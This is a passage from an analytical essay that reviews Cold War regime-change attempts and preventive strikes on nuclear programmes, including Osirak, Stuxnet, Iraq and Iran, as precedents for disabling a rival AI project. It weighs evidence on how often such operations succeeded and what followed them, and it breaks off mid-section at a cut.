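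China's leaders also had to guess what the Americans wanted. In late September Panikkar reported that they believed an American force in North Korea would go on to attack Manchuria and return the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek to power (State Department (1950)). MacArthur's orders forbade him to cross the Chinese border or bomb beyond it, but they were secret, and Beijing probably would not have believed them.

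Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu River in mid-October and attacked South Korean units on October 25. Three days later an American assessment, quoted by Korean War Online, still held that the best time for China to intervene "has long since passed". In late November a much larger Chinese offensive drove the UN forces out of the North, and Seoul fell again in January 1951.

Washington then gave up on conquering the North. As UN troops approached the parallel again in February, Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked Marshall to limit how far they could go. A later 1951 directive, published by the State Department, called for an armistice and for South Korean control up to a defensible line no farther south than the parallel. The two sides signed an armistice in July 1953. CFR Education's *Korean War in 1950 (UNSC)* estimates that more than two million people died on the peninsula, as many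 as 70 per cent of them civilians. The war lasted 37 months, although the UN forces had largely achieved their original aim within about three.

The historian William Stueck, whom CFR Education cites, defends the crossing by arguing that the Chinese threat became credible only when the advance had too much momentum to stop. This explains well why Truman went ahead, with an election weeks away and a beaten enemy in retreat, but it justifies the decision less well because his own staff had identified the danger before Inchon. He could also have sent only South Korean troops across. His staff thought this would reduce the risk of intervention leading to general war, though it might not make intervention less likely. It is unclear whether the South Korean army could have defeated the North alone.

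### Iran, Guatemala and Grenada

In three well-known successes, no outside power fought seriously to save the government.

**Iran, 1953.** Mohammad Mossadegh, the prime minister, had nationalised the British-owned oil industry, and Britain had organised a boycott of Iranian oil. The CIA and Britain's SIS paid politicians, newspapers and street gangs, and persuaded the shah to sign a decree dismissing Mossadegh. The first attempt failed on the night of August 15, when Mossadegh's guards arrested the officer who brought the decree, and the shah fled abroad. On August 19 crowds and army units overthrew Mossadegh, and a general chosen by the shah replaced him. Historians disagree about how much of this was the CIA's work and how much was that of Iranian officers and clerics acting for their own reasons. The Soviet Union, which shared a long border with Iran, did nothing to save Mossadegh.

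In 1954 the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's president, Jacobo Arbenz, who had taken uncultivated land from the American-owned United Fruit Company and bought weapons from Czechoslovakia. The CIA armed a few hundred exiles, gave them some aircraft, and ran a radio station that greatly exaggerated their numbers. The exiles won almost no battles. The Guatemalan army could have beaten them, but its commanders feared that American marines would invade next, so they pressed Arbenz to resign.

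In 1983, a faction of Grenada's ruling Marxist party killed the prime minister, Maurice Bishop. Six days later, the United States invaded the island of about 100,000 people with several thousand troops. Several hundred Cubans, mostly construction workers, were there and some fought, but Fidel Castro refused to send reinforcements. Nineteen Americans died, and most of the fighting ended within days.

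In Iran and Guatemala, the United States could succeed without defeating the national army if enough officers abandoned the government. It found those officers in armies that the governments had not built and did not fully control. In Grenada, it succeeded through overwhelming force.

The longer-term results varied. The shah remained a close American ally for 25 years, until the revolution of 1979 brought a deeply hostile government to power. Guatemala's new ruler was assassinated in 1957, and a civil war that began in 1960 killed some 200,000 people over 36 years. Grenada held an election in 1984 and has remained a democracy.

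### The Bay of Pigs

The CIA tried to repeat its Guatemala operation in Cuba, using some of the same officers. It trained about 1,400 exiles to land on the coast, hold a beachhead and, the planners hoped, set off defections or a revolt. President Kennedy approved the plan soon after taking office in 1961. He wanted to be able to deny American involvement, so he ruled out using American troops and cancelled a second round of air strikes. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs on April 17. Two days later they were out of ammunition, and Castro's forces captured nearly 1,200 of them.

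Castro's forces defended Cuba with Soviet-bloc weapons but without Soviet troops. The army was new, because Castro had dissolved the old one after taking power in 1959. His colleague Che Guevara had been in Guatemala City in 1954 and had seen the consequences of leaving the old officers in place. The Cuban police also rounded up tens of thousands of suspected opponents around the time of the landing.

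*Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke, 2018) describes a trade-off that fits this case well: a force small enough to hide is usually too small to defeat a strong government. Newspapers had written about the planners' operation in advance, and it was still too small to succeed.

Cuba was already moving towards Moscow. The two governments had signed a trade agreement in February 1960, and Soviet-bloc arms followed. The invasion sped this up. Castro publicly called his revolution socialist on April 16, 1961, the day after the first air strikes, and once the invasion failed he had good reason to expect a better-organised attack. Washington gave him more reason that autumn with a new sabotage programme, Operation Mongoose, and the CIA was also plotting to kill him.

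In the spring of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. By October roughly 40,000 Soviet troops were there. He wanted to protect Castro, and probably also to make up for the shortage of missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Bay of Pigs invasion only partly explains the missile crisis, but it made it believable that the missiles were there to defend Cuba, and it gave Castro a reason to accept the risk. Kennedy ended the crisis partly by promising not to invade Cuba.

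O'Rourke classifies the American campaign of 1960–61 as an attempt to keep a nearby state subordinate, and the campaign of 1961–68 as rollback against a Soviet ally. The first campaign was meant to keep Moscow out of the Caribbean, but it helped bring the state under Soviet protection.

### The Reagan Doctrine

In the 1980s President Reagan armed rebels fighting several Soviet-backed governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The columnist Charles Krauthammer named this policy the Reagan Doctrine in 1985.

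The largest programme was in Afghanistan, where the Soviet army invaded in December 1979 to rescue a failing communist government. The CIA sent weapons to the rebels through Pakistan's intelligence service. O'Rourke puts the cost at more than $6.6 billion over the decade. The Soviet army lost nearly 15,000 soldiers before it completed its withdrawal in February 1989. The Afghan government survived until April 1992, a few months after Moscow stopped supplying it. The victorious rebel factions then fought one another for Kabul.

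In Angola, the United States and South Africa backed a rebel movement, UNITA, against a government supported by tens of thousands of Cuban soldiers. A settlement in December 1988 led to the Cubans' withdrawal and to independence for neighbouring Namibia. UNITA did not win the war, which continued with interruptions until government troops killed the group's leader in 2002.

The Contras, the rebels whom Reagan supported in Nicaragua, never held a major town. Congress cut off military aid to them in 1984, but White House officials secretly continued it, partly with profits from arms sales to Iran. The left-wing Sandinista government lost power in an election in February 1990. Many Nicaraguans probably voted to end the war and the American trade embargo, so the pressure may well have affected the result even though the rebels had lost on the battlefield.

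Supporters of the doctrine argue that it helped to end the Soviet Union by draining its budget, humiliating its army and showing that communist gains could be reversed. The evidence for the budget claim is weak. In 1987 the CIA estimated that seven years of war in Afghanistan had cost Moscow about 15 billion roubles, a few per cent of its military spending at most. The fall in oil prices in 1986 did more damage, and growth had already been slow for years.

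The timing also weakens the case for the American Stinger missiles, which are often credited with forcing the Soviet Union out of Afghanistan. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and told colleagues that October that he wanted to leave. The missiles reached the fighting in September 1986, so they may have hastened the withdrawal but didn't prompt his wish to leave.

The events that broke up the Soviet Union also happened in places where the doctrine was hardly applied. Gorbachev loosened censorship and the party's control, and in 1989 he declined to use force to save the governments of Eastern Europe. Nationalist movements then grew in the Soviet republics. After a failed coup by hardliners in August 1991, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus dissolved the union.

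Defeat in Afghanistan could have contributed to this indirectly, by discrediting the army and making Soviet leaders more reluctant to send it anywhere. This is the best version of the argument, and the defeat is plausible as a secondary cause. The argument is much harder to make for Angola or Nicaragua.

The rebels and dissidents of the 1980s probably did better partly because the Soviet Union, which protected their opponents, was already in decline. O'Rourke writes that Washington had largely avoided rollback after its early failures and returned to it when weaknesses in the Soviet system created an opportunity. In Poland, the independent trade union Solidarity already had more than nine million members when covert American aid began.

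### How often the attempts succeeded

O'Rourke made the most complete count of American attempts at regime change during the Cold War. She defines regime change as an operation to replace another state's effective political leadership by significantly changing its ruling elite, administration or institutions. An attempt is covert if the United States does not publicly acknowledge its role, and overt if it openly uses military force. She counts a campaign against a country as one case, even if it includes several years of invasion plans, sabotage and assassination attempts. She required at least three primary documents for each case.

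She counts an attempt as a success if the forces the United States backed came to power. By this standard, 25 of 64 covert attempts between 1947 and 1989 succeeded, or 39 per cent. Four of the six overt attempts also succeeded (Lebanon, the Dominican Republic, Grenada and Panama), and those in North Korea in 1950 and Libya in 1986 failed. Six cases are too few to say much about open force in general, since the success rate would have fallen from two-thirds to half if one of the successes had failed.

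The averages combine kinds of target that had very different results. The following tally uses O'Rourke's list of cases but leaves out two covert plans that Washington abandoned before carrying out.

| Purpose of the attempt | Covert successes | Overt successes |
|---|---|---|
| Overthrow a military rival or break up its alliance (rollback) | 3 of 23 | 0 of 2 |
| Stop a state from joining the rival's side or becoming a threat | 12 of 24 | 1 of 1 |
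| Keep a state in the region politically subordinate | 10 of 17 | 3 of 3 |

The three successful rollbacks (Afghanistan, Nicaragua and Poland) all came from campaigns of the 1980s, and every earlier attempt failed. O'Rourke also finds that covert operations replaced the government in 10.3 per cent of cases when the target was a Soviet ally, 42.9 per cent when it was nonaligned and 69.6 per cent when it was an American ally.

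Success also depended on the method. Nine of 13 coup attempts succeeded, and the parties the United States backed won in three-quarters of the 16 cases where it interfered in elections. Support for armed dissidents succeeded in only four of 35 cases. No assassination plot succeeded, although two leaders died in coups the United States supported.

Armed dissidents did badly partly because they started out weak and so needed large supply operations, which are hard to hide. Infiltration was another problem. Herbert Weisshart, a CIA officer whom O'Rourke cites, put the odds that the security police had penetrated an anti-Soviet cell of ten people at 50 per cent. If each member carried the same independent risk, it was only about 7 per cent per person, but a network of a hundred such people would almost certainly contain an informer. This helps explain the failure in Albania.

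*The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, offers a different explanation of the failures from O'Rourke's, attributing them largely to how American agencies organised their planning. That might explain some botched operations, but it does not obviously explain why Soviet allies were so much harder to overthrow than American ones.

### What followed a success or a failure

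Removing a government is meant to solve a problem between two states, so O'Rourke also looked at what happened afterwards. One of her measures is the militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. During the Cold War, a typical country had a 5.2 per cent chance of such a dispute with the United States in any ten-year period. The chance was 5.6 per cent after a successful covert overthrow and 50 per cent after a failed attempt.

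Failed attempts did harm partly because the operations seldom stayed secret. In more than 70 per cent of cases, people in the target country publicly accused the United States at the time, so a government that survived usually knew who had tried to remove it. Surviving governments moved further from American positions in UN votes, according to Ryan Grauer's review in *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021). Targeted countries were more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing, especially where the attempt had failed.

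O'Rourke argues that the old government usually had strong reasons for defying Washington, such as public opinion or a real security interest, and that even a successful overthrow left its replacement with the same reasons. The new leader either disappointed Washington by resisting its demands or looked like a puppet at home by complying with them. About half of the governments that came to power through such overthrows later fell to assassination, revolution, war or a coup.

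In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) studies governments that many different countries imposed on others over two centuries. He includes only successful attempts, so his data cannot show how often attempts succeed. He finds that imposed regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, and does not make conflict between the intervening and target states less likely.

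Downes gives two main reasons, according to the Cato Institute's event announcement *Catastrophic Success*. The target's army may disintegrate, leaving armed men without pay or orders. The new ruler also has to answer to both the intervener and people at home, who often want different things. In *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change and the Survival of Leaders*, Downes (2021) argues that the danger of violent removal is greatest when the intervener only replaces the leader and pays little attention to the institutions that would support the new one.

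### What the counts cannot show

O'Rourke thinks states attempt regime change only when they see a lasting conflict of interests and can identify a plausible replacement for the current rulers. The 39 per cent success rate applies to governments that American officials had already judged worth attacking and possible to replace. The rate would probably be lower for hostile governments in general, since officials must have passed over many that looked hopeless.

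The same problem affects the figures on later conflict. Failed attempts were concentrated among Soviet allies, which were more likely to clash with the United States anyway. O'Rourke tries to correct for this by matching each target with two similar countries that Washington left alone, based on factors such as military strength, alliances and past disputes. She still finds that attempted regime change made later disputes more likely. However, matching can only remove measured differences, and she says it is one piece of evidence among several.

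Some of the successes are also doubtful as successes.

- In Italy (twice), France, Japan and Chile the United States was helping a ruling party to stay in power. O'Rourke explains why she includes these five cases, and all of them count as successes. Without them the covert rate falls to 20 of 59, or 34 per cent.
- Several of the parties that Washington paid for were already ahead in the polls, and some of the coups might have happened without it.
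- Afghanistan counts as a success of the 1979–89 campaign, although the government that the rebels were fighting lasted until 1992.

The recorded success rate could instead be too low, because a perfectly secret success would leave no trace. O'Rourke thinks this is unlikely to matter much, since the CIA's internal histories contain no cases she had missed.

American presidents kept attempting overthrows despite this poor record, which Grauer finds hard to square with O'Rourke's claim that they weighed costs and benefits rationally. Joshua Rovner, who introduces the same set of reviews, suggests that leaders may try operations that are unlikely to succeed when they expect to escape the blame. Some of these operations also seemed beforehand to require few resources, and Iran and Guatemala had made them look easy.

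### When overthrow worked

The presence of a foreign protector is the best single predictor that an attempted overthrow will fail. Soviet troops reversed the Hungarian revolution, Chinese troops saved North Korea, and Cuban troops helped keep the Angolan government in place. In Afghanistan, the rebels took Kabul only after the Soviet army had left and Soviet supplies to the government had stopped. Similarly, in Chad, the US-backed rebel leader Hissène Habré captured the capital in 1982, some months after Libya had withdrawn the troops protecting his opponents.

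Attempts to overthrow a government could fail even when no outside power fought to protect it. No foreign army came to defend Albania, or Cuba in 1961, and both governments won easily. The Contras faced no Soviet or Cuban army and still could not take a major town.

It is also hard to know before the fighting starts which powers will act as protectors, so a rule that depends on knowing this is not much help in deciding whether to attempt an overthrow. American officials misjudged China in 1950, when Mao himself was unsure whether to intervene. Three years later, the Soviet Union did not intervene when a pro-American government took power in neighboring Iran.

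Whether a target was small or poor predicts success less well than one might expect. Grenada, Guatemala and Albania were all weak, but overthrow failed in Albania. In O'Rourke's statistical model of targets' characteristics, material strength has no significant effect once she controls for alliances, type of government and other features. She suspects this is partly because strong targets were often Soviet allies, and partly because a few elections in powerful friendly countries distort the result. The loyalty of the army and police seems to have mattered more. Officers deserted Mossadegh and Arbenz, whereas Castro and the Albanian communists had built security forces that depended on the regime's survival. This may be why coups worked so much more often than rebellions.

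The case for limited aims rests mostly on Korea, where the United States restored a border but failed to destroy a state. But removing a government is always an unlimited aim from that government's point of view, and in Grenada it worked within days. Germany and Japan after the Second World War are even larger exceptions. The Allies abolished Germany's central government. In Japan they kept the emperor and worked through the existing cabinet and civil service, but they disbanded the armed forces and imposed a new constitution. They occupied both countries for years and left behind stable, friendly states. But they had first won a total war, and neither government had a protector left.

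Limiting the aim helped in Korea mainly because it kept China out. A limited aim might also keep a protector out elsewhere, provided the protector believes the aim is limited. It does less to make a new government last. Grenada and Panama, where the United States removed the military ruler Manuel Noriega in 1989, both stayed fairly stable and friendly, and each had a democratic government or election result to restore. Grenada had been a parliamentary democracy until 1979, and in Panama the man who took office had apparently won an election that Noriega annulled seven months earlier.

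## Destroying a weapons programme without overthrowing its government

A government that only wants to destroy a rival's weapons programme avoids some of the problems that ruined many attempted overthrows. It doesn't need an exile army, disloyal officers inside the target country or a replacement ruler. But it does need to know where the programme is, and the government it leaves in power may restart the programme.

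Disarming strikes are the closer precedent for dismantling an AI project, partly because nuclear programmes also depend on expensive facilities, scarce equipment and a fairly small group of experts. The attacker's motive is similar too. Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, writes that a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke force when it crosses an important military threshold, and that the nuclear threshold is the clearest example. Those who fear superintelligence expect a similar threshold. The comparison is weaker in that an AI developer can copy a trained model onto other machines, which nobody can do with a reactor.

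### Preventive war against the Soviet Union

American officials began to discuss striking first almost as soon as they had the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build it, argued in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would not let any country that was not a firm ally make such weapons, and would destroy any such programme before it became a threat. The idea of preventive war became widespread, according to the historian Gentile, but leaders were often cryptic about it because it violated an American ideal of never striking first.

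The United States lacked the means to destroy the Soviet weapons programme before it produced a bomb. It had about 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947. According to Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country. American intelligence also knew too little about the programme to target it. Days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A strike on the programme alone was therefore hardly an option, and the debate was about a full war in which the Soviet army could have occupied Western Europe.

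The Soviet test made some officials bolder. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned him. A week later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Major General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter he could break up Russia's atomic bases in a week.

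Marc Trachtenberg's article "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988) treats such remarks as part of a much broader pattern. He argues that the shifting nuclear balance strongly influenced American policy between 1949 and 1954 because officials expected to lose their advantage. In September 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to Dulles that if the arms race became unbearable, the country might have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". The following May, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately starting a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a real menace.

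Trachtenberg later extended the argument in a book, which Jervis, Betts and colleagues reviewed in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (2012). Richard Betts praises Trachtenberg for admitting that the evidence had changed his mind about how common preventive motives were. But Betts also finds him a bit too sympathetic to the logic of such motives, and not concerned enough with the difference between preventive and pre-emptive war.

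Talk of a preventive attack on the Soviet Union was common, but neither Truman nor Eisenhower adopted the policy. NSC 68 accepted that American atomic forces could deliver a powerful blow, but said they would not be enough by themselves to improve the country's position in the Cold War. A draft policy paper by the National Security Council (1954) named agreement with Moscow and large-scale military action as the only ways to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. It said that starting such action was unacceptable to the United States and its major allies. A passage still in brackets added that if the communist leaders concluded an American attack was coming, they might feel they had to start the war themselves.

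Practical obstacles explain most of the restraint before 1950, but less of it by 1953, when the United States had more than a thousand warheads and a far larger bomber force. By then the objections of allies, the likely destruction of European cities and the question of what to do with a defeated Russia probably mattered more. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war thought the country could safely dominate an escalating conflict.

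### Planning to attack China's programme

China looked like an easier target. In the early 1960s it had a handful of nuclear facilities, no nuclear weapons, and a worsening quarrel with its protector, the Soviet Union. According to one adviser, President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the decade. William Foster, the head of his arms control agency, remembered him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities.

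In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to trace how far the planning went. Officials explored three ways to destroy the programme.

- *Acting with the Soviet Union.* In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy to the test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's programme or accept American action. A Pentagon paper written before the trip described a series of steps that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with joint air strikes. Khrushchev showed no interest. He said that countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest, and that having them would make China more restrained.
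- *Sending commandos from Taiwan.* Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of the Nationalist leader, discussed this in Washington in September 1963. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou without being shot down. He wanted no second Bay of Pigs.
- *Bombing.* The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack in December 1963. It required so many sorties that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

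McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to both Kennedy and Johnson, later dismissed all this as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The documents show that the planning was serious. Kennedy's intent is harder to establish, and historians still disagree about what he meant when he told Harriman to ask about "action".

Almost no one had examined how much a Chinese bomb would matter. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did so in a study of about 100 pages that circulated in October 1963. He concluded that the bomb would not change the military balance in Asia. American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach the United States, and Beijing mainly wanted to deter an attack on its territory. He expected China to remain cautious, though he worried that its neighbours might become more accommodating.

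In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, which examined the attack itself. He thought destroying the facilities would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But American intelligence might not have found all the targets, China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and an unprovoked attack would hurt the United States politically almost everywhere. The attack would also only "buy some time", perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground and behind stronger air defences. Johnson thought a covert raid was the most politically feasible method, but a team of 100 Nationalist saboteurs could only badly damage a facility, not completely destroy it, and hitting several sites at nearly the same moment would be difficult.

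Johnson's doubts about intelligence turned out to be justified. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, and they believed there was a reactor for making it at Baotou. But the first Chinese bomb used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which a raid on Baotou alone would have left standing. Relying on faulty intelligence, Johnson had described the Lanzhou plant as incomplete and possibly impossible to complete. It had produced its first satisfactory weapons-grade uranium by mid-January 1964, three months before he finished his study.

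On September 15, 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China test its bomb rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and the president agreed the same day. They kept the option of attacking the facilities if a war with China began for other reasons. They also wanted to approach the Soviet Union again about joint action. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. China exploded its first device on October 16.

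It is hard to say which reason for restraint was decisive. The president was running on a peace platform in an election seven weeks away. Burr and Richelson give most weight to his wish to avoid a war with China while the conflict in Vietnam was growing. The Soviet refusal removed the only version of the plan that might have had international support. Robert Johnson's analysis gave officials good arguments for waiting, but the president may have read no more than a summary.

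### Living with a nuclear China

After the test, Washington applied containment to China's nuclear programme. It used trade controls to keep advanced technology from the programme, watched it by satellite, and promised to defend US allies in Asia.

The forecast that China would be cautious was mostly right. China fought border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it did not use its bomb as cover for a campaign of conquest. Burr and Richelson suggest that the bomb may even have sped up the reconciliation with Washington, because President Nixon thought China's nuclear potential made a fresh approach necessary. The Soviet Union became the more frightened of the two superpowers. In August 1969 it threatened China's nuclear facilities, five years after it had refused to discuss the matter with Bundy.

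The decision not to attack China's nuclear programme also had harmful consequences. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and its arsenal was one of the reasons India developed its own and tested a device in 1974. China later helped Pakistan, reportedly by supplying a weapon design. George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, had objected in December 1964 that Robert Johnson gave too little weight to the effect of an attack on the spread of nuclear weapons. Later events partly support Rathjens, although it is not clear that delaying China's programme by four or five years would have stopped India or Pakistan.

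Burr and Richelson write that an attack would "undoubtedly" have done far more harm than good. Their judgement is reasonable, but "undoubtedly" is too strong for a claim about a war that did not happen.

### Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Supporters of the raid have long argued that it kept Saddam Hussein from having a nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait nine years later. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that the attacks on Iraq and later Syria delayed both countries' nuclear programmes much longer than technical setbacks would have.

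Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and reached a different conclusion, that the attack triggered a new, secret weapons programme. It also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, because the government could no longer hope to take plutonium from a French reactor and had to enrich uranium. The programme was grossly inefficient, but by 1991 Iraq was close to a nuclear weapons capability.

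Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear programme much. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt to use it that way. The attack may also have made Saddam more determined. The programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000, according to an often-repeated but probably rough estimate.

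The disagreement depends on what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. He was at war with Iran and had shown interest in nuclear weapons, so he might well have started a serious programme anyway, with a working reactor to help him. If so, the raid could have delayed him. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence that Iraq had not organised a weapons programme by 1981 makes this less likely but does not rule it out. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that the raid ended the danger. Iraq's programme became larger and more secret, and stopping it took a war and years of inspections.

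### Syria and Stuxnet

Israel's second attack of this kind had a better outcome. On September 6, 2007, its aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. American intelligence concluded that it was a nearly finished plutonium reactor, built with North Korean help. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, later judged that the building was very likely a reactor. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. The Syrians cleared the site, and there is no good evidence that they built another reactor.

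Syria depended on a foreign supplier for the reactor and, as far as outsiders know, had no other route to a bomb. Civil war broke out in 2011 and left the government with more urgent problems. So although the raid destroyed the reactor, the war may explain much of the long delay. INSS itself warns that Israel's enemies have learned from both attacks and made later targets harder to destroy.

Sabotage can damage a weapons programme without air strikes. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, infected the controllers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010.

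Obama administration officials reportedly estimated that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. This seems high, because Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept rising during 2010 and it soon had more centrifuges than before. The worm also spread beyond Natanz, and security researchers discovered it in June 2010, which allowed Iran to look for it. Stuxnet's clearest advantage was that it did not start a war.

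### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders on June 13, 2025. The United States joined on June 22, dropping 14 of its largest penetrating bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and firing cruise missiles at Isfahan. Six months earlier, *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (Messmer 2024) had cited Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a warning about the risks of miscalculation.

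Estimates of the damage differed widely. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, but the Pentagon said in July that it was closer to two years. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because rebuilding an industry with many thousands of centrifuges could take years, while a government that already has highly enriched uranium might need only a small hidden plant to make enough material for a few bombs.

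The IAEA estimated that on the day of the first attack Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. By the agency's yardstick, that would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Before the war, inspectors regularly visited Iran's plants and measured the stock. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, and although it later allowed some visits to undamaged sites, it kept inspectors out of the three that the United States had bombed. In November the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify the stockpile for five months and had lost track of what Iran held.

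The United States and Israel began a second campaign against Iran in February 2026, about eight months after the first. This time they also killed the supreme leader, which went well beyond a disarming strike. The second campaign is some evidence that they did not think the first had delayed Iran's nuclear programme for long enough, although Iran's missiles and internal unrest also influenced the decision.

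Bombing alone could not account for the missing uranium in either campaign. An attack can bury containers or block a tunnel, but someone still has to go in and measure what is there. Killing the head of state also made it harder to convince the survivors that the attackers only wanted to disarm them.

### When states attack, and whether it works

In a 2010 article, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Comparing pairs of states year by year, they found that a state was more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policies were far apart, and if the country with the programme was highly autocratic.

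As Fuhrmann also notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, actual attacks are rare, so including attacks that governments only considered provides more cases for statistical analysis. But this counts Kennedy's planning against China alongside the raid on Osirak. The results are therefore a better guide to which programmes alarm other states than to which ones those states will bomb. They also offer little evidence about attacks on a country that already has nuclear weapons, as China now does.

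In a second article, published in 2011, Kreps and Fuhrmann found that past attacks had limited success in delaying the target's progress, and concluded that the conditions that had helped earlier attacks were mostly absent in Iran. There are few cases, and many of the attacks took place during wars, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of a raid. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly judges that a precise attack may halt a programme for a while, but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

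### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Iraq is the nearest thing to a paired test of disarmament and overthrow, because the United States tried both on the same ruler.

The American-led coalition fought the Gulf War of 1991 to get Iraq out of Kuwait, as the UN had authorised, and stopped once it had done so, after about 100 hours of ground fighting. The aim was to restore a border, much like the original aim in Korea, but this time the winners did not go on to the enemy's capital. Some accounts list the war as a failed rollback because Saddam Hussein survived it, but overthrowing him was not its aim. The confusion is understandable, since President George H. W. Bush had publicly urged Iraqis to remove Saddam, though he did not help the Shia and Kurdish rebels who rose up in March. Covert attempts to overthrow Saddam did fail, but those came later in the 1990s.

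The bombing of Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1991 Gulf War was less successful than it seemed at the time. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air campaign began, and inspectors later found more than twenty. Farley, in *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*, credits the war with effectively ending the programme, which is true of the war and its settlement together but not of the bombing alone.

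The ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UN and IAEA inspectors could search the country, and sanctions would stay until Iraq complied. Iraq hid a great deal at first and secretly destroyed some weapons without keeping proper records. The inspectors nevertheless dismantled the nuclear facilities, removed the weapons-grade uranium and supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. In 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons, and the inspectors destroyed the main plant the following year.

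The inspectors left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and did not return for nearly four years. Without them, American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence, and in October 2002 they wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned that November and found no sign that the nuclear programme had been revived. The United States invaded anyway in March 2003. Record (2004) describes the larger policy behind the invasion as a "counterproliferation war", meaning the use of force to keep hostile governments and groups from getting such weapons.

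The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to find the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant chemical or biological stockpiles. The invasion overthrew the government within weeks, but there was no weapons programme left to destroy. Well over 100,000 Iraqis died in the violence that followed.

This comparison favours inspections and sanctions, with some reservations. The inspectors worked in a country that had just lost a war, and Saddam cooperated partly because he feared another attack. Sanctions also did serious harm to ordinary Iraqis. Braut-Hegghammer writes that containment "crumbled" between 1991 and 2003, and smuggling and diplomatic fatigue had weakened the sanctions by the end. The Survey Group thought that Saddam wanted to resume at least some weapons work once sanctions were lifted. Inspections and sanctions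 had disarmed Iraq, but it is less clear that they could have kept it disarmed for another twenty years.

### Rebuilding time

How much a disarming strike achieves depends heavily on rebuilding time, the time a target needs to restore a destroyed capability. Robert Johnson estimated this at four or five years for China. Rebuilding time is slightly different from the delay an attack causes, which is how much later the target gets a weapon than it would have without the attack.

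The amount of work an attack adds to a weapons programme can differ a lot from the delay it causes if the government changes its pace in response. Suppose a programme has six years of work left at its current pace, and an attack adds another three. If the government then doubles its pace, it will finish in four and a half years, a year and a half earlier than if nobody had attacked. Estimates of how long an attack on chips and data centres would delay an AI project also need to account for a change of pace.

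Three things seem to matter most for rebuilding time.

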